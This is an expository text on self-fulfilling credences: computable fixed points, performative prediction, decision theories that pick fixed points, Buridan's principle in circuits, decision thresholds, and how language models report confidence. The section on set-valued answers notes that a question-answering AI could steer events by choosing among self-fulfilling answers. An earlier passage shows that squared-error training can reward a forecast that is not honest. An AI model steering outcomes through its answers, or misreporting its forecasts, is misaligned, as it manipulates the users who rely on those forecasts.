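Between 1/3 and 2/3, the graph of f lies just above the diagonal, just below it or exactly on it. Suppose a program could take any name of s and print a fraction within 1/10 of a fixed point. Given the name 0, 0, 0, ..., it prints a fraction after reading m entries. Those entries also fit s = 2^-m, where the answer must be within 1/10 of 2/3, and s = −2^-m, where it must be within 1/10 of 1/3. No fraction is that close to both, so no program can do this for every s.

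This argument works only if the graph stays close to the diagonal along a whole stretch. Suppose instead that the graph starts above the diagonal, comes very close to it only near 1/3 and near 2/3, and ends below it. A program can then find a point in between, say 1/2, where the graph is clearly above or below the diagonal. If it is above, there is a fixed point to the right of 1/2, and if it is below, there is one to the left. The program can repeat this on the smaller interval.

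For the same reason, every computable f has a computable fixed point. *Effective Choice and Boundedness Principles in Computable Analysis* (2009) explains this for the equivalent problem of finding where a function equals zero. If the fixed points fill some interval, that interval contains a fraction, which a program can print. If they don't fill any interval, the middle third of every interval contains a fraction x where f(x) ≠ x, so the search can always narrow the interval further. But no program can always tell which case it is in.

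An agent may face infinitely many such problems, such as one climber for each sentence of arithmetic. Suppose s is 2^-k for a sentence with a proof and −2^-k for a sentence with a refutation, where k is the number of steps a program needs to find the proof or refutation. For all other sentences, s is 0. A program can approximate every s, and every climber has a computable fixed point. But no program can find a fixed point for each climber, because its values would be near 2/3 for provable sentences and near 1/3 for refutable ones, and no program can separate these two kinds of sentences.

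### Two or more credences

When two credences depend on each other, a single computable function may have no computable fixed point. Orevkov discovered this in 1963, and Baigger carried the result over to computable analysis in 1985. *Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem* (Brattka, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018) shows that finding a fixed point for two or more credences is exactly as hard as Weak Kőnig's Lemma, a principle about trees.

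Here, a tree is a collection of finite strings of left/right choices that contains every beginning of every string in it. According to the lemma, if a tree contains infinitely many strings, some endless path never leaves it. To follow such a path, we have to choose at each fork a branch that goes on forever. A program can confirm that a branch ends, but in general it can't confirm that a branch goes on forever, so it may follow one that ends after a million forks.

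For example, suppose each fork assigns the next sentence of arithmetic to a left or right pile. A string of n choices belongs to the tree unless a search of n steps finds a provable sentence on the right or a refutable one on the left. The tree is infinite, because no search ever rules out correct choices. Any endless path separates all provable sentences from all refutable ones, which no program can do, so no program can print an endless path.

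"Equivalent" means that a device that solves either problem would let a program solve the other. A device that returns an endless path through any infinite tree would let a program find a fixed point of any continuous function after consulting the device once. A device that finds fixed points for two credences would let a program find an endless path through any infinite tree, but a device that finds them for only one credence would not.

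To encode a path in two credences, we can first write each endless path through the tree of sorted sentences as a number between 0 and 1, with one digit for each choice. The set A of these numbers contains no computable number. The pairs (x, y) in which x or y belongs to A form a grid of vertical and horizontal lines on a square. No program can print both coordinates of a point on this grid, because at least one of them is in A and therefore not computable. The grid is connected, and Brattka and colleagues show how to turn any connected set of this kind into a computable function that moves every point slightly except those in the set, which are its fixed points.

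With a single credence, a connected set is either one point or an interval, which contains fractions. If f has only one fixed point, a program can always find it by dividing the possible credences into small regions and discarding each region once approximations of f prove that it contains no fixed point. Eventually all the remaining regions are close to the fixed point. This search works for any finite number of credences.

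An agent can find a fixed point if the world reacts mildly enough to its credences. A function has Lipschitz constant L if changing the input by some distance changes the output by at most L times that distance. If the function from the agent's credences to the corrected ones has L below 1, it has only one fixed point. The agent can find it by repeatedly replacing its credences with the corrected ones, because each correction multiplies their distance from the fixed point by at most L.

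A constant above 1 doesn't help, however close to 1 it is. Suppose f has constant 6, and let

g(c) = 0.9998 · c + 0.0002 · f(c).

The functions f and g have the same fixed points, but g has a constant of at most 0.9998 + 0.0002 · 6 = 1.001. Brattka and colleagues show that finding fixed points is as hard for functions with constant 6 as for any others, so it is also that hard for functions with constant 1.001. When the constant is exactly 1, as with the climber in the wind, the problem is easier than Weak Kőnig's Lemma but still not computable.

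### Nearly correct credences

Brouwer noticed that an approximate version of his theorem does give a method for finding approximate fixed points. A program can search through lists of fractions, as a logical inductor does to find its prices, until it finds a list c for which it can prove, by approximating f(c), that f(c) is within 1/1000 of c. The search always ends because an exact fixed point exists and any list of fractions close enough to it will pass this test.

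A credence that is nearly correct once adopted may still be far from any true fixed point. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) studies a function f whose only fixed point is 0.8. In one version, f moves every credence below 0.8 up by 3% of its distance from 0.8, and maps every higher credence to 0.8. A credence of 0 is then off by only 0.03 · 0.8 = 0.024, although it is 0.8 away from the fixed point. If f covers only 0.1% of the distance, a credence of 0 is off by only 0.0008, and applying f repeatedly from there takes about 4,400 rounds to get within 0.01 of the fixed point.

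An agent that knows a Lipschitz constant L below 1 can still bound its distance from the fixed point, which is at most its present error divided by 1 − L. With L = 0.97 and an error of 0.024, the bound is 0.8, which is exactly the distance in the example. No such bound exists for constants of 1 or more. If the wind adds a millionth to the climber's chance, a credence of 1/3 has an error of a millionth, but the only fixed point is 2/3.

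The better credence depends on what the agent is for. If the agent only needs a forecast close to the resulting chance, 0 is a good answer in the example, since the chance is then 0.024. Scoring rules can also favour 0 over the fixed point. The expected squared error is 0.8 · 0.2² + 0.2 · 0.8² = 0.16 with a credence of 0.8, but 0.024 with a credence of 0. Training a system to minimise squared error therefore favours announcing 0 over 0.8. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any scoring rule that makes honesty the unique best policy when the forecast doesn't affect the event can favour a credence that is not a fixed point in some case where it does. For yes/no events with a known Lipschitz constant, they also design rules that keep the best announcement as close as we like to the chance that results from it.

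The search may also take far too long, as it does for a logical inductor. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that no method is likely to avoid this in general. The paper studies models that change the data they are about, such as a spam filter that spammers learn to evade. The goal is to find a model that would barely change if it were retrained on the new data. Retraining finds one if the model's effect on the data is weak enough. Once the effect is slightly stronger, finding one is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game, for which computer scientists don't expect an efficient algorithm. The proof mixes a function with the identity, as we did with f and g.

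*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an efficient method that uses random predictions and works even if the world's reaction changes abruptly with the prediction. Suppose a lamp lights exactly when the announced probability is below 1/2. A forecaster could announce 0.49 half of the time and 0.51 the other half. The lamp then lights half of the time, and an observer who treats 0.49 and 0.51 as roughly equal finds the forecasts accurate on average, although each forecast is still wrong by 0.51. Perdomo proves that a program can learn random forecasts that pass a large collection of such tests, with an average error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trials.

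Passing these tests doesn't make a forecast useful. If there is no wind and no limit on the climber's chance, every credence c is a fixed point, with an expected squared error of c(1 − c). A credence of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated, but its expected error is 1/4, the largest possible, while credences of 0 and 1 have no error. Perdomo proves more generally that a forecaster can pass every test of this kind and still have the worst possible expected error.

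### Choosing a fixed point by its consequences

The climber would presumably prefer a credence of 1 to a credence of 0, although both are correct once he has adopted them. In *FixDT* (2023), Abram Demski describes a decision theory that allows this preference to settle the matter. The name is short for "fixed-point decision theory", and the idea comes largely from Scott Garrabrant. The agent starts with a function f that describes how it thinks the world would respond to each set of credences it might adopt. It then follows two rules:

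1. Its credences must be a fixed point of f.
2. Among the fixed points, it picks the one with the highest expected utility.

An agent that drops the first rule and adopts whatever credence has the best results may not get those results. Suppose a credence of 0.9 in success would lead to a 0.7 chance of success, and every fixed point would lead to a lower chance. An agent that adopts 0.9 for this reason already expects to succeed with probability 0.7. If its real credence is therefore 0.7, the chance of success is f(0.7), which may be much lower.

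The theory can treat ordinary actions in the same way. If a robot's motor runs whenever the robot is confident that it will, the robot can start the motor by adopting a high credence that it will run. The robot doesn't need a separate list of actions, because an action is just something in the world that responds to the robot's credences.

Demski requires f to be continuous so that a fixed point exists. Demski argues that f describes the agent's beliefs, not the objective facts, and that we can regard continuity as a limit on the agent's self-knowledge. The liar threshold sentence X really does become false as soon as the agent's credence in it reaches 1/2, but an agent with this limit represents the jump as a steep slope and adopts a credence close to 1/2. I find this argument convincing for an agent that knows its credences only through names, because no program could compute the jump from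 those names.

The harder question is how the agent could learn f. It never observes probabilities, only what happens. Demski considers an agent that mixes several hypotheses about f and gives more weight to those that pull its credence towards what then happens. Suppose the climber mixes the true hypothesis, f(c) = c, with a pessimistic one, f(c) = c/2. If the pessimistic hypothesis has weight w, the mixture is

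(1 − w) · c + w · c/2 = (1 − w/2) · c.

For any positive w, the only fixed point of the mixture is 0. The climber adopts this credence and never makes the leap. Both hypotheses predicted that, so the pessimistic one never loses weight.

Demski suggests that an agent may still learn some fixed points. A fixed point is attracting if nearby credences produce chances even closer to it, and repelling if they produce chances further away. Suppose a motor runs with probability f(c) = 3c² − 2c³, where c is the robot's credence that it will run. The fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. At a credence of 0.9 the motor runs about 97% of the time, so hypotheses that push the credence towards 1 gain weight. At 0.51 it runs about 51.5% of the time, so hypotheses that pull the credence back to 1/2 lose weight. The robot can therefore learn 0 and 1, but not 1/2.

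This is fine for a motor, but an attracting fixed point can have a much worse outcome than a repelling one. In Demski's example, a news network forecasts bank runs that its forecasts help to cause. Each week there are about 5% more runs than it forecast, so honest reporters keep raising their numbers. The network could cut its forecasts by 10% to discourage runs, but viewers might notice and add the 10% back. Engineers could also build motors that favour good outcomes, but then the motor would be making part of the decision.

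Demski offers these arguments as reasons for pessimism, not as a proof. In a review of the post, Vanessa Kosoy doubts that being limited to attracting fixed points is so bad. Kosoy sketches an agent that watches two systems without knowing which one it controls and which one behaves like a fair coin. If the fixed points are attracting, the agent learns from the record which system it controls and can then steer it. If the controllable system responds in a way that makes the fixed points repelling, the agent has only one fixed point, so it has nothing to choose.

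### Answering with a set of probabilities

An agent that acts for itself may as well pick the fixed point it likes best. In a system that only answers questions, this freedom is a risk, because the system could steer events by choosing its answer. The economists Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts. Some researchers propose asking AI systems only for private predictions, such as how likely an event would be if nobody read the answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the user will read the answer, so the question is about a situation that won't occur.

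In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also see the answer. If the system announces 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, that number becomes correct, so the system can choose among three self-fulfilling answers. Heitzig proposes that it should announce a set of probabilities, determined by a rule that leaves it no choice.

Let f(C) now be the probability of success if the system announces the set C. We could require only that f(C) belong to C, but then {0.1} and {0.9} would both qualify, as would the useless answer "anything from 0 to 1". Heitzig's condition, called strong self-consistency, is

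C = {f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C}.

A founder who hears the set C may narrow it down to a smaller subset C′ and act as if that had been the answer. The condition requires that every such choice result in a probability of success in C, and that every number in C result from some such choice. The empty set also counts as a subset and represents the system giving no answer, so C always contains the probability of success in that case.

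To find such a set, let F(C) be the set of probabilities that can result from subsets of C. Enlarging C can add members to F(C) but never remove any. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, any such operation has a smallest fixed point, a set with F(C) = C that every other such set contains. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, this theorem doesn't require continuity, and it identifies a single answer. Heitzig proposes that the system should always announce this smallest set. The set is never empty, and if the announcement doesn't affect the event, it contains only the event's ordinary probability. It covers the whole range from 0 to 1 only if no smaller set is strongly self-consistent.

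Suppose we allow only intervals as answers, and the probability of success rises continuously with the number announced. Suppose also that announcing an interval never produces a probability outside the range that announcing its individual members would produce. The smallest self-consistent interval then runs between the probability without an answer and the fixed point that repeated correction reaches from there. For example, if the startup would succeed with probability 0.4 without an answer, and 0.8 is a repelling fixed point, repeated correction leads down to the fixed point at 0.1, so the answer is "between 0.1 and 0.4".

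This answer leaves out the self-fulfilling values 0.8 and 0.9. Heitzig therefore also defines a variant that must include every self-fulfilling number, which gives "between 0.1 and 0.9" in that paper's version of the example. The system makes no choice in either case, but its designers have to choose between the variants. The result also depends on what happens when the system declines to answer. Sets also don't solve the problem of the mind reader who responds to an agent's interval by picking a chance outside it.

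For practical use, Heitzig restricts the answers to a finite list of intervals. The calculation then ends after a known number of steps, and its result contains the exact answer and reproduces itself to within any precision chosen in advance. But the calculation involves rounding, and a program that has only approximations of f(C) can't always round exactly. The program also needs an estimate of f(C) for every answer the system might have given, although the system observes only what follows the answer it gave. Heitzig leaves open how to obtain these estimates.

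## Acting on a credence near a threshold

The rain program's credence can be any number from 0 to 1, but the program either announces rain or stays silent. Every rule of the form "act if the credence is above t" therefore switches abruptly from not acting to acting at t, and no program can follow such a rule exactly for all the credences it might have. How much this matters depends on how long the program can take to decide and how much it loses if it breaks the rule.

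### Buridan's principle

An agent can take too long to choose even when it would accept either option. In the story of Buridan's ass, named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, an ass halfway between two bales of hay starves because it has no reason to prefer one. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 2012) turns the story into a proof about physical devices.

Suppose the bales are at positions 0 and 1, the ass starts at x, and A_t(x) is its position after t seconds. If the ass starts at a bale, it stays there, so A_t(0) = 0 and A_t(1) = 1. If A_t(x) varies continuously with x, it takes every value between 0 and 1. So there is a range of starting points from which the ass has not reached either bale after t seconds. This is true for every t, including times long enough for the ass to starve.

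Lamport's principle is that no device can guarantee a discrete choice within a fixed time if its input varies continuously. For example, a driver who stops at a railway crossing has to either wait or cross. The driver crosses if they arrive long before the train and waits if they arrive after it. By continuity, some arrival times in between leave the car on the track when the train comes.

The principle resembles the theorem that computable functions have no jumps, but it also applies to devices that may give either answer in close cases. The overlapping test, which returns "above 0.49" or "below 0.51" after reading one entry of a name, is consistent with the principle because each entry is a fraction, so the program's input is already discrete. If a measuring instrument supplied that fraction, the principle applies to the instrument, which had to select between neighbouring fractions.

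Engineers first met the problem in circuits. In *Metastability Lecture*, Molnar describes the LINC, a laboratory computer from 1963 that could skip an instruction when an outside signal was on. The signal went to several circuits, each storing one binary digit of the next instruction's address. Counting from 01111 to 10000, for example, requires all five digits to change. If the signal changed at the wrong moment, only some of the digits changed, and the computer went to an unintended address. Molnar's group added a single circuit, called a synchronizer, to read the signal first and pass the result to the others. The computer still occasionally lost control because the synchronizer sometimes failed to settle on 0 or 1.

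Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, explains why. Between its two stable states, such a circuit has a balance point, like a ball on top of a hill. The voltage moves away from this point exponentially, so a circuit that starts at a distance V_0 from it reaches a clear verdict, at distance V_1, after a time of

τ · ln(V_1/V_0),

where τ is a constant of the circuit. If τ is 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), halving the starting distance adds only about 7 picoseconds. But no fixed wait is enough for every starting distance.

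In practice, engineers wait long enough to make failures acceptably rare. In one of Ginosar's examples, a circuit comes close to its balance point two million times a second, but a wait of one nanosecond makes the average time between failures 4 × 10^29 years. In another, low voltage and high temperature raise τ to 100 picoseconds. The circuit comes close to its balance point far less often, but with the same wait it still fails every minute or two. Tripling the wait raises the average time between failures to more than 1,000 years.

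A program that reads the name of a credence needs about one more entry each time the distance from the threshold halves, so the number of entries grows logarithmically as that distance shrinks. *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter* (Branicky 1993) proves that logarithmic growth is also the best possible for a device that decides which of two buttons someone pressed first. If the presses are ε seconds apart, the time the device needs grows in proportion to ln(1/ε).

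### Objections to the principle

Many people have refused to believe this. Molnar recalls a reviewer who rejected an early paper, arguing that an expert like themselves would already have known about the problem if it were so important. According to Lamport's note on *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, designers realised in the 1950s that no circuit can always decide in time, but they forgot this and had to rediscover it in the early 1970s.

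The most common suggestion is to have the device do something definite, such as stop, whenever it can't decide. Lamport replies that it must then decide whether it is undecided. Branicky's proof likewise covers devices with a third output that means "I don't know".

Another suggestion is to add noise, since the slightest vibration topples a ball balanced on a knife edge. *On the Glitch Phenomenon* (Lamport and Palais 2017, written in 1976) treats noise as one more unpredictable input. Noise prevents anyone from knowing which inputs will cause a delay, but it can push the ball towards the balance point as easily as away from it. At any given moment, the state of a circuit with two stable states varies continuously with its starting point. The paper considers the objection that the circuit must jump because its final state is always 0 or 1, but this jump exists only if we allow unlimited time.

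It is harder to say whether the physical world is continuous in the way the proof requires. Quantum measurements have discrete results, such as an electron's spin being up or down. Lamport analyses a device that decides by measuring spin and finds that the electron has some chance of moving so fast that it passes between the two detectors. Lamport doesn't claim to have an argument that covers every device. Branicky points out that some reasonable models that mix discrete and continuous quantities allow a perfect arbiter, so continuity needs a proof for each kind of device.

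No experiment could show that a decision takes unlimited time. Lamport and Palais conclude only that a device must occasionally take far longer than usual. I think we should rely on this weaker claim, which the circuit failures support.

Comparing stored numbers avoids the problem, because a computer normally reads a bit only when its voltage is clearly in the range for 0 or for 1. A program that rounds its credence first can therefore meet any deadline that leaves time for rounding, but it may place the credence on the wrong side of the threshold.

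### What an error costs

Tests for language models usually give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing is always worthwhile. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that each question should state a threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing. At credence p, the expected score for answering is

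p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t. The rain program's penalties of one and nine points correspond to thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9.

When the credence p equals the threshold t, answering and abstaining have the same expected value. An agent that acts on an estimate within e of its credence makes the wrong choice only if the threshold lies between the two. In that case the credence is within e of t, so the expected loss is at most e/(1 − t).

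| Threshold t | Penalty | Largest loss from an error of 0.01 | Error that costs at most 0.01 points | Entry of the name that is accurate enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.0025 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1 | 0.0001 | 14 |

(*Why Language Models Hallucinate* prints a penalty of 2 for the threshold 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

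An error of 0.01 in an agent's estimate of its own credence hardly matters when the threshold is 0.75, but at a threshold of 0.99 it can lose the agent a whole point, the most it can earn from a question. An agent that is certain of the answer but estimates its credence at 0.99 abstains and gives up a sure point. An agent whose credence is just above 0.98 may estimate it at just above 0.99 and answer, at an expected loss of almost one point.

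Most errors don't change the agent's decision, because most credences are not close to the threshold. If an agent's credences are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and it overestimates each by 0.01, its average loss per question is 0.01²/(2(1 − t)) points, where t is the threshold. This is 0.0002 points when t is 0.75 and 0.005 points when t is 0.99.

The factor 1/(1 − t) is the difference between the scores for a right and a wrong answer. The same calculation works for other choices between acting and not acting. Let D be the difference between what the agent gains by acting if the statement is true and what it gains if the statement is false. To keep the expected loss below some amount, the agent must know its credence to within that amount divided by D. Suppose protecting an orchard saves $90,000 if there is frost and wastes $10,000 if there isn't. The threshold is 0.1 and D is $100,000, so an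 error of 0.001 costs at most $100.

A stake ten times as large requires an estimate of the credence that is ten times as precise. If the agent has a name of its credence, this takes only three or four more entries. If it estimates the credence from random simulations, this takes a hundred times as many runs, because the typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs.

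Developers also use penalties like these as rewards in training. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), each fixed penalty trains a model for only one threshold. With a penalty of λ, answering has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know" when the credence is above λ/(1 + λ). The rule also gives every wrong answer the same penalty, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* itself calls the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a false trichotomy.

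A small error is harmless here because the two options have the same value at the threshold. In the following cases, another quantity jumps at the threshold, so even a tiny error can cause a large loss.

### When others react to the verdict

Suppose an insurer must pay a farmer $10,000 if a program's credence in a drought is above 0.5. When the credence is close to 0.5, the two verdicts may be equally good by the program's criteria, but the farmer gets $10,000 if the credence is 0.5001 and nothing if it is 0.4999. Computing more digits doesn't rule out a dispute, because the credence could be even closer to 0.5.

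The contract could instead let the payment rise steadily from nothing at 0.45 to $10,000 at 0.55. An error of 0.001 then changes the payment by at most $100. Logical inductors use the same idea in their continuous indicator. Lamport's example is a person who can't choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream and takes half of each. But some farmers then receive half a payment when they needed a whole one or none, and many actions can't be divided.

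If the action cannot be done in part, the agent can randomise. The insurer could pay the full amount with a probability that rises from 0 to 1 over the same range, so an error of 0.001 changes the farmer's chance of being paid by at most one percentage point. An agent that does this sometimes takes the worse option on purpose. Under the scoring rule, an agent that randomises between t − δ and t + δ loses at most δ/(8(1 − t)) points on average, which is 0.01 points if t is 0.75 and δ is 0.02. Two farmers in the same position may also get different results.

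The probability has to change gradually. In a note on *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport mentions a 2008 newspaper article that proposed settling very close elections by coin toss to avoid disputes over the exact count. But suppose officials toss a coin whenever the lead is below 100 votes. A lead of 100 then guarantees a win, while a lead of 99 gives only an even chance, so lawyers will argue about that one vote. If the leader's chance rose steadily from 50% at a tie to 100% at a lead of 1,000, each extra vote would add only 0.05 percentage points. Voters would have to accept that a candidate with fewer votes sometimes wins.

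A gradual change can also occur without anyone designing it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes one model's abstention rate as a smooth function of its confidence.

### When two components disagree

Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program independently, hoping that the versions will not share mistakes. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) shows that nobody can guarantee consistent results if the versions compare numbers of finite precision. Two versions may each calculate a credence correctly to within rounding error, yet get 0.50001 and 0.49999, which fall on opposite sides of a threshold of 0.5.

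Two parts of a system that disagree about a signal can do more damage than if they had agreed on either value. Ginosar describes a spacecraft in which two synchronizers read the same signal, and one settled on 1 and the other on 0. As a result, too many units switched on at once, which destroyed the power supply during a ground test.

*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) measured such disagreements in a mixture-of-experts language model. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model's routers score many small subnetworks, called experts, and activate only those with the highest scores. During reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's answers and another computes how to update the model. The two programs may add the same numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. If two experts are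 nearly tied for the last active place, the change in rounding is enough to make the programs activate different experts.

On 2,048 mathematics problems, about 10% of the routers chose different experts in the two programs, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. Routers choose experts by their scores, which are not credences, but a small change in a score can switch the choice just as a small change in a credence can near a threshold. Even rare disagreements can cause trouble if a program makes enough comparisons. If each comparison has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disagreement, a thousand independent comparisons have a 63% chance of at least one.

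Adding a third answer, "unsure", for estimates near the threshold prevents two components from returning opposite verdicts. Suppose each component's estimate is within 0.001 of the credence, and each returns "yes" above 0.51, "no" below 0.49 and "unsure" in between. Their estimates differ by at most 0.002, so one can never return "yes" while the other returns "no". But near 0.51, one may return "yes" and the other "unsure", so the system needs a response to "unsure" that is compatible with both verdicts, such as asking a person. If credences are spread evenly, 2% of cases fall inside the margin and need this extra handling.

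The margin should usually be narrower near 0 and 1. Pruss (2023), in *Thresholds and precision*, observes that we can distinguish 0.999 from 1 but probably not 0.700 from 0.701. Also, under the scoring rule, the same error lowers the score 25 times as much at a threshold of 0.99 as at 0.75.

Randomising makes disagreement worse unless the components share the result. Two components that each toss a fair coin disagree half of the time.

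The most direct remedy is to decide once, store the result and have every component read it. The LINC's synchronizer did this, which added a short delay and the risk that one bad result would cause errors in every component that read it. Ma and colleagues do the same by recording which experts were active when the model generated an answer and reusing that choice during training. This made large discrepancies between the generation and training programs ten times less frequent and slowed training by only 3.45%. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls this technique the most important change specific to mixture-of-experts models for keeping such training stable.

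A stored routing choice can go out of date. As training changes the routers, they might select other experts, and *PR2* (2026) points out that these experts may not receive any training signal while the old choice is still used. Its method tries to predict the new choices instead. *Router Drift Control* (2026) lets the routers choose again and uses the size of the disagreement between the old and new choices to decide which answers to leave out of training, so it loses some training data.

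### When a decision keeps changing

Some decisions can be revised, so the agent keeps checking its credence. Suppose the rain program controls an awning and checks every minute whether its credence in rain is above 0.5. If small errors move its estimate back and forth between 0.499 and 0.501, the awning may open and close all day. Each change adds wear to the motor, even though both positions are almost equally good.

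Separate thresholds for switching on and off solve this. The program might open the awning when its estimate rises above 0.52 and close it only when the estimate falls below 0.48. Fluctuations within this range then have no effect. But the awning's position now depends on its history as well as on the credence, and the awning may stay in the worse position for a long time. Under the one-point rule, this loses at most 0.04 points per check if the estimates are accurate. If each change loses a whole point, the separate thresholds are still worthwhile when they prevent at least one change in every 25 checks.

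When changing course is dangerous, an agent may do better to commit to its first choice. Lamport describes a driver at a railroad crossing who keeps switching between the brake and the accelerator. Waiting and crossing may both be safe, but starting one and then switching to the other is not. Buridan's principle still applies to an agent that commits, because the first choice can still take too long. Committing also prevents the driver from reacting to something new, such as a second train.

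An agent can even expect to change its decision without having made a mistake. Pruss describes an agent whose credence is below a threshold but who is confident that it will soon be above it. Suppose the rain program has a threshold of 0.9 and a credence of 0.87 in rain, and is about to read a barometer that always falls before rain but also falls on 46% of dry days. The probability that the barometer falls is 0.87 + 0.46 · 0.13, or about 0.93, and the credence in rain would then rise to about 0.94. The program is therefore 93% sure that it will soon announce rain, but it is right to wait, because if the barometer doesn't fall, it won't rain, and a false announcement would lose nine points. If the program used separate thresholds to avoid reversing its decisions, 0.95 to start announcing rain and 0.85 to stop, it would stay silent even after the barometer fell and lose about 0.36 points on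 average.

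## What language models can report about their own confidence

The agents discussed so far have one credence in each statement, but a language model has no single number of this kind. Researchers use the word "confidence" for at least four quantities, which can differ for the same answer.

### Four quantities called confidence

A language model reads a text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A separate program, the sampler, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose a user asks which city hosted a certain conference, and the model answers "Lyon". Its confidence could then mean any of the following:

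- the next-token probability, which the model gave to "Lyon" just before the sampler picked it
- the sample frequency, which is the share of "Lyon" among the answers when someone asks the same question many times
- the stated confidence, which is the number the model writes when the user asks how sure it is
- the probe reading, which comes from a small program that researchers train to predict whether the answer is right from the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output.

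If the model first writes reasoning that ends in "so it was Lyon", the next-token probability of "Lyon" in the final answer will be close to 1, even if half of the other samples contain reasoning that leads to Grenoble. The next-token probability also depends on wording, since a model may divide its probability between "Lyon" and "It was Lyon".

Next-token probabilities and probe readings have a fixed number of bits, a sample frequency such as 87/100 is a fraction, and a stated confidence is usually a whole percentage, so an outside program can compare any of them with a threshold exactly. But a sample frequency only estimates how likely the model is to give the answer. With 100 samples, its typical error can be as large as five percentage points.

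The model cannot look up these numbers while writing. The sampler receives its token probabilities and passes back only the chosen token. Later steps can use activations stored from earlier ones, which may carry related information, but not the final list of probabilities. The model also cannot see the results of the other samples or the probe, because the samples come from separate runs and the probe is a separate program. When the model writes "90%", the sampler picks those tokens the same way as any others.

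*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* compared several of these quantities in four models, including GPT-4o. Stated confidence was worse than next-token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. But stated confidence helped predict when the models would decline to answer, even after controlling for next-token probability. The activations just before the answer contained information that neither measure captured.

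### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A system's stated confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, putting each question to each model three times. The models had to choose one of four answers and state the probability that it was right. Some questions required the models to do a calculation or picture moving objects. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

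Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier score among the models, 0.103 (lower is better). A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367.

Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always giving 25% as the confidence. A score worse than this doesn't prove poor calibration, because a model that always gives 70% and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has an expected score of 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.21. However, a perfectly calibrated model can't have an expected score above 0.25, so Flash-Lite's confidence clearly did not match its accuracy.

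Other tests compare stated confidence with accuracy directly. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. In one condition, the 123 answers in this range had an average stated confidence of 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. This gap of 15.6 percentage points is far larger than the typical sampling error of about 3 points. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its stated confidence over a wider range.

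On proof tasks in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12 points for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 13 for Claude Opus 4.5, the smallest gaps among the models tested. The gap was only 0.8 points at GPT-5.2's highest confidence level, so large gaps are not inevitable. According to the paper, the three developers may have trained their models in some way that ties confidence to correctness.

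### Whether a model knows its own probabilities better than others do

A model could be well calibrated without privileged access to its own states, because an outside observer can also judge which questions are hard. Philosophers say a person has privileged access to a mental state if they can know about it in a way that others cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can feel but others must infer from your behaviour.

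Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether models have such access to their own probabilities. They used 21 open models (1.5 to 405 billion parameters), so they could compute the probability each model gives to any sentence. Their first experiment used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, like "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". For each pair, they measured how much more probable the model made one sentence than the other. They then asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one reply.

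If a model has privileged access, its replies should follow its own sentence probabilities more closely than the probabilities of a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. The correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities was never above 0.25, so one accounts for at most about 6% of the variation in the other. The models were good at judging grammar, so they had not simply misunderstood the questions.

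A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result. It included random sequences of words, where neither choice is correct, so a model can't do well by knowing the right answer. The study did not include closed models, and Song and colleagues accept that larger models might do better.

Training may help models report on themselves. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour, such as the second character of an answer they would give. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained on the same facts did. Song and colleagues object that the experiment did not control for how similar the models were. The trained models also failed when the answer was long, and they had no advantage in predicting whether a hint would sway them.

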